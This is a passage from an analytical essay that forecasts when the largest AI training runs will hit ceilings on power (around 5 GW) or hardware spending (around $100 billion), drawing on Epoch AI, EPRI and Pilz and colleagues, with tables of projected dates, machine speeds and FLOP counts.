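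Whitfill and colleagues never ask how much power the computing would draw. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated cost and power separately for the leading AI supercomputer:

| | Speed in H100-equivalents | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | $50 billion |
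| June 2029 | 8 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The building would add about $90 billion to the cost of the 2030 machine. The machine's 2 million chips would be 1% to 27% of world production that year. Pilz and colleagues thought chip makers could supply that many, so their main doubt was still whether the machine could get enough power.

Colossus 2 is about six months ahead of this trend, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 compared with a projected 920,000 or so. Its power draw is less clear. Epoch AI writes that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, which would be almost exactly on trend, but by Epoch's own multipliers, 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips would draw about 1.8 GW at full load. Either way, a shortage of power had not slowed the leading machine by late 2026.

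### One machine, two ceilings

To compare the two approaches on equal terms, take Colossus in March 2025 as the starting point and let it grow until it hits a limit on power or on spending. The time this takes is:

Years to the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ starting level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If no machine can draw more than 5 GW, the top of Epoch AI's range for a single campus, the limit is 16.7 times Colossus's power. The leading machine's power grows 2.0× a year, so it would reach that limit in 4.06 years, in April 2029. If instead nobody will spend more than $100 billion on the hardware for one machine, the limit is 14.3 times Colossus's cost. At 1.9× a year, the leading machine's cost would reach it in 4.14 years, in May 2029.

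The dates are close because the two ceilings allow machines of nearly the same size. At Colossus's $23 per watt, $100 billion buys 4.3 GW. If the spending ceiling were $50 billion, training runs would reach it in April 2028, a year before the power ceiling. If the power ceiling were 1 GW, they would reach it in December 2026. The one-month gap also means little because the growth rates are rounded. With the unrounded rates, 1.95× for power and 1.92× for cost, training runs reach the spending ceiling first instead.

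Doubling a ceiling delays when training runs reach it by only 12 months for power and 13 for spending. Whether one campus can get 5 GW or 10 GW therefore changes the projected date by one year. Errors in the starting figures also move the date. The estimate of Colossus's power is uncertain by 10% or 15%, which moves the date by two or three months. The estimate of its cost could be wrong by a factor of three, which would move the date by 20 months in either direction.

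The growth rate of power is less certain than that of cost, though. Pilz and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.6× to 2.2× a year for power, which puts the 5 GW date between October 2028 and March 2031. The interval for cost, 1.8× to 2.1×, puts the $100 billion date between October 2028 and September 2029. If the $100 billion also has to cover the building, at the $10 billion per gigawatt that Pilz and colleagues assume, about $70 billion is left for hardware and training runs reach the ceiling seven months earlier.

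EPRI's growth rates give similar dates from a different starting point. If a single training run drew 100 MW in early 2025 and the power per run grew 2.6× a year, a run would reach 5 GW in early 2029, or in late 2028 at 2.9× and early 2030 at 2.2×. Single runs draw less power than the leading machine but have been catching up with it.

### Growth after the ceiling

The two formulas give similar growth in training compute until power or spending reaches a limit. Power growing 2.0× a year and energy efficiency growing 1.34× multiply to 2.7×, while spending growing 1.9× and price-performance growing 1.49× multiply to 2.8×. Once power or spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as energy efficiency or price-performance, respectively. The table assumes 100-day runs that use the whole machine at 40% utilization.

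| | 5 GW ceiling | $100 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling reached | April 2029 | May 2029 |
| Machine's speed then, in FLOP/s | 1.1×10^22 | 1.5×10^22 |
| Largest 100-day run then, in FLOP | 3.8×10^28 | 5.1×10^28 |
| Growth per year afterwards | 1.34× | 1.49× |
| Growth over the next five years | 4.3× | 7.3× |
| Largest 100-day run five years later, in FLOP | 1.6×10^29 | 3.8×10^29 |

Before the ceiling, computing grows tenfold in a little over two years. Afterwards, tenfold growth takes about eight years under the power ceiling and six under the spending ceiling. The choice between dollars and watts hardly affects the date of the slowdown, but it accounts for most of the difference between the forecasts after that. A forecaster who thinks power is the limit but multiplies by the growth in price-performance will project 7.3× as much computing after five years instead of 4.3×. To reach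 that projection, her 5 GW machine would need 8.5 GW.

The table's run at the 5 GW ceiling uses 3.8×10^28 FLOP, about a fifth of the 2×10^29 FLOP run for which Epoch AI says 5 GW would be enough. The figures differ because Epoch AI assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the FLOP, and a run of more than 300 days, which triples them. Those assumptions raise the table's figure to 2.3×10^29. FLOP forecasts are comparable only after correcting for number format and run length, which matter more here than the ceiling.

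The annual rates of 1.34× and 1.49× are not fully comparable because they cover different hardware and different years. Together they imply that dollars per watt fall by 10% a year, a stronger claim than the evidence on dollars per watt supports.

Rates measured on the same hardware lead to different results. For the leading machines alone, Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency grew 1.34× a year and price-performance 1.36×, which compound to 4.3× and 4.7× over five years. In the chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, price per rated watt rose about 10% a year. If that continued for five years, efficiency would grow faster than price-performance, and a power ceiling would allow about 1.6 times as much growth as a spending ceiling. The gap between 4.3× and 7.3× could therefore be real, absent or reversed, depending on how dollars per watt change.

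If a machine reaches both the $100 billion and 5 GW ceilings at once, the trend in dollars per watt determines which one continues to limit computing. If dollars per watt fall, the hardware to fill 5 GW costs less each year, so power remains the limit and computing grows as fast as energy efficiency improves. If they rise, $100 billion fills less of the site each year, so money remains the limit and computing grows as fast as price-performance improves.

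All these figures assume the owner replaces the whole machine with the newest chips. At a site with fixed power, the owner has to remove old chips before adding new ones, and replacing all the chips at 5 GW costs about $115 billion at $23 per watt. An owner who replaced a quarter of the chips each year would spend $29 billion a year and have a machine about 68% as fast as an all-new one. Its speed would still grow 1.34× a year, but about 16 months behind the all-new machine.

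FLOP counts also leave out some improvements in new hardware, such as faster memory and links. On Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents, NVIDIA's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput Epoch AI had calculated. If training comes to depend more on running agents, progress under a power ceiling might be faster than 1.34× suggests, but nobody has measured by how much.

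### From a fleet to a single run

A single training run could use only part of the power available to AI data centers nationally. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to have 30 GW in 2030. The company with the most capacity might hold 33% of that, and could give perhaps 80% of its share to one run at the moment the run starts. The run would then have 26% of the national total, or about 8 GW.

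No company has come near that share. Colossus 2 draws 1 to 2 GW, which is 4% to 7% of the US total even if a single run uses the whole machine, and the largest runs have used far less than the full capacity of the largest machines. EPRI notes that OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference. The 26% is a guess at what a determined company could do, and it will become outdated if customers' use of AI grows faster than training.

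The largest run uses a smaller share of the fleet than it could, so it can keep growing after the fleet stops. If US AI capacity froze at 27 GW at the end of 2026, a 1 GW run could double almost three times before it reached 26% of that, which would take until autumn 2029 at one doubling a year. The company would first have to own a third of all US capacity, and then take computing away from its paying customers.

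Compute shares lead to the same conclusion. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the world's AI computing has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. It grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. If Grok 4 trained for 100 days, it would have needed about 1% of the world's AI computing in mid-2025. If runs of that length kept growing 5× a year, the largest would take 8% of the world total in mid-2030 with world computing growing at the faster rate, and 26% at the slower one. A developer could manage 8%, but 26% would require a single company to hold more than a quarter of all AI computing.

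In the longer run, the fleet does become a limit. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) extends EPRI's path of tenfold growth in five years and gets 500 GW of US AI data centers in 2035, which would use more electricity than all American customers buy today. If the leading machine kept growing at its past rate, it would reach 240 GW by then, almost half of the 500 GW.

A training run's size depends on its share of the fleet, how long it lasts and how many sites it uses. Before the ceiling, power doubles each year, so the annual growth factor of the leading machine's computing is twice that of the hardware term alone. Each factor of two in share, length or sites therefore moves the date of the slowdown by one year.

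| Change from the base case | Effect on the size of the run | Growth slows |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: all of one 5 GW campus for 100 days | 1× | April 2029 |
| Inference takes half of the campus | 0.5× | April 2028 |
| The run can stretch to 200 days | 2× | April 2030 |
| The run can stretch to 270 days | 2.7× | September 2030 |
| The run uses two such campuses | 2× | April 2030 |
| Several sites, Epoch AI's low case (2 GW) | 0.4× | December 2027 |
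| Several sites, Epoch AI's central case (8 GW) | 1.6× | December 2029 |
| Several sites, Epoch AI's high case (45 GW) | 9× | June 2032 |

The share of a developer's largest machine that goes to training affects when growth in its training runs slows only if that share changes. A developer that always uses half of the machine for training has runs half the size, but their growth slows on the same date. The slowdown comes earlier if inference takes a growing part of each site, and later if the developer gives more of each site to training.

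Lengthening runs offers a one-time gain in compute, which developers may have used up by the time they reach the 5 GW ceiling. Recent frontier runs have lasted around 100 days, and the longest that EPRI found among large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B. If runs keep lengthening at their recent pace, they will reach Epoch AI's limit of about nine months (270 days) well before the 5 GW ceiling. EPRI expects competition to hold runs to about 200 days in 2030. A 270-day run also finishes almost six months after a 100-day run that starts on the same day, which offsets part of the gain.

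Spreading training across several sites has the widest range of effects, from 2 GW to 45 GW, because the effect depends on how much power a company can secure and whether the sites can work as one machine. During training, the sites must keep exchanging updates to a shared model. Google has already trained Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly built training clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. Epoch AI estimated that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second, which it considers on trend, would support runs of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, so it expects power to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. According to EPRI, the delay between sites thousands of miles apart is low enough for training in principle, but longer distances make training less efficient and require a lot of new fiber.

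The distance between campuses also determines which power limit a developer can avoid. Two campuses 30 miles apart have separate grid connections but may share a utility, so using both can get around a slow connection but not a regional shortage of generation. Avoiding a regional shortage requires sites on different grids, hundreds of miles apart, and developers have less experience with training at that distance. Adding a second campus would not raise a spending limit, since it needs as many chips as the first.
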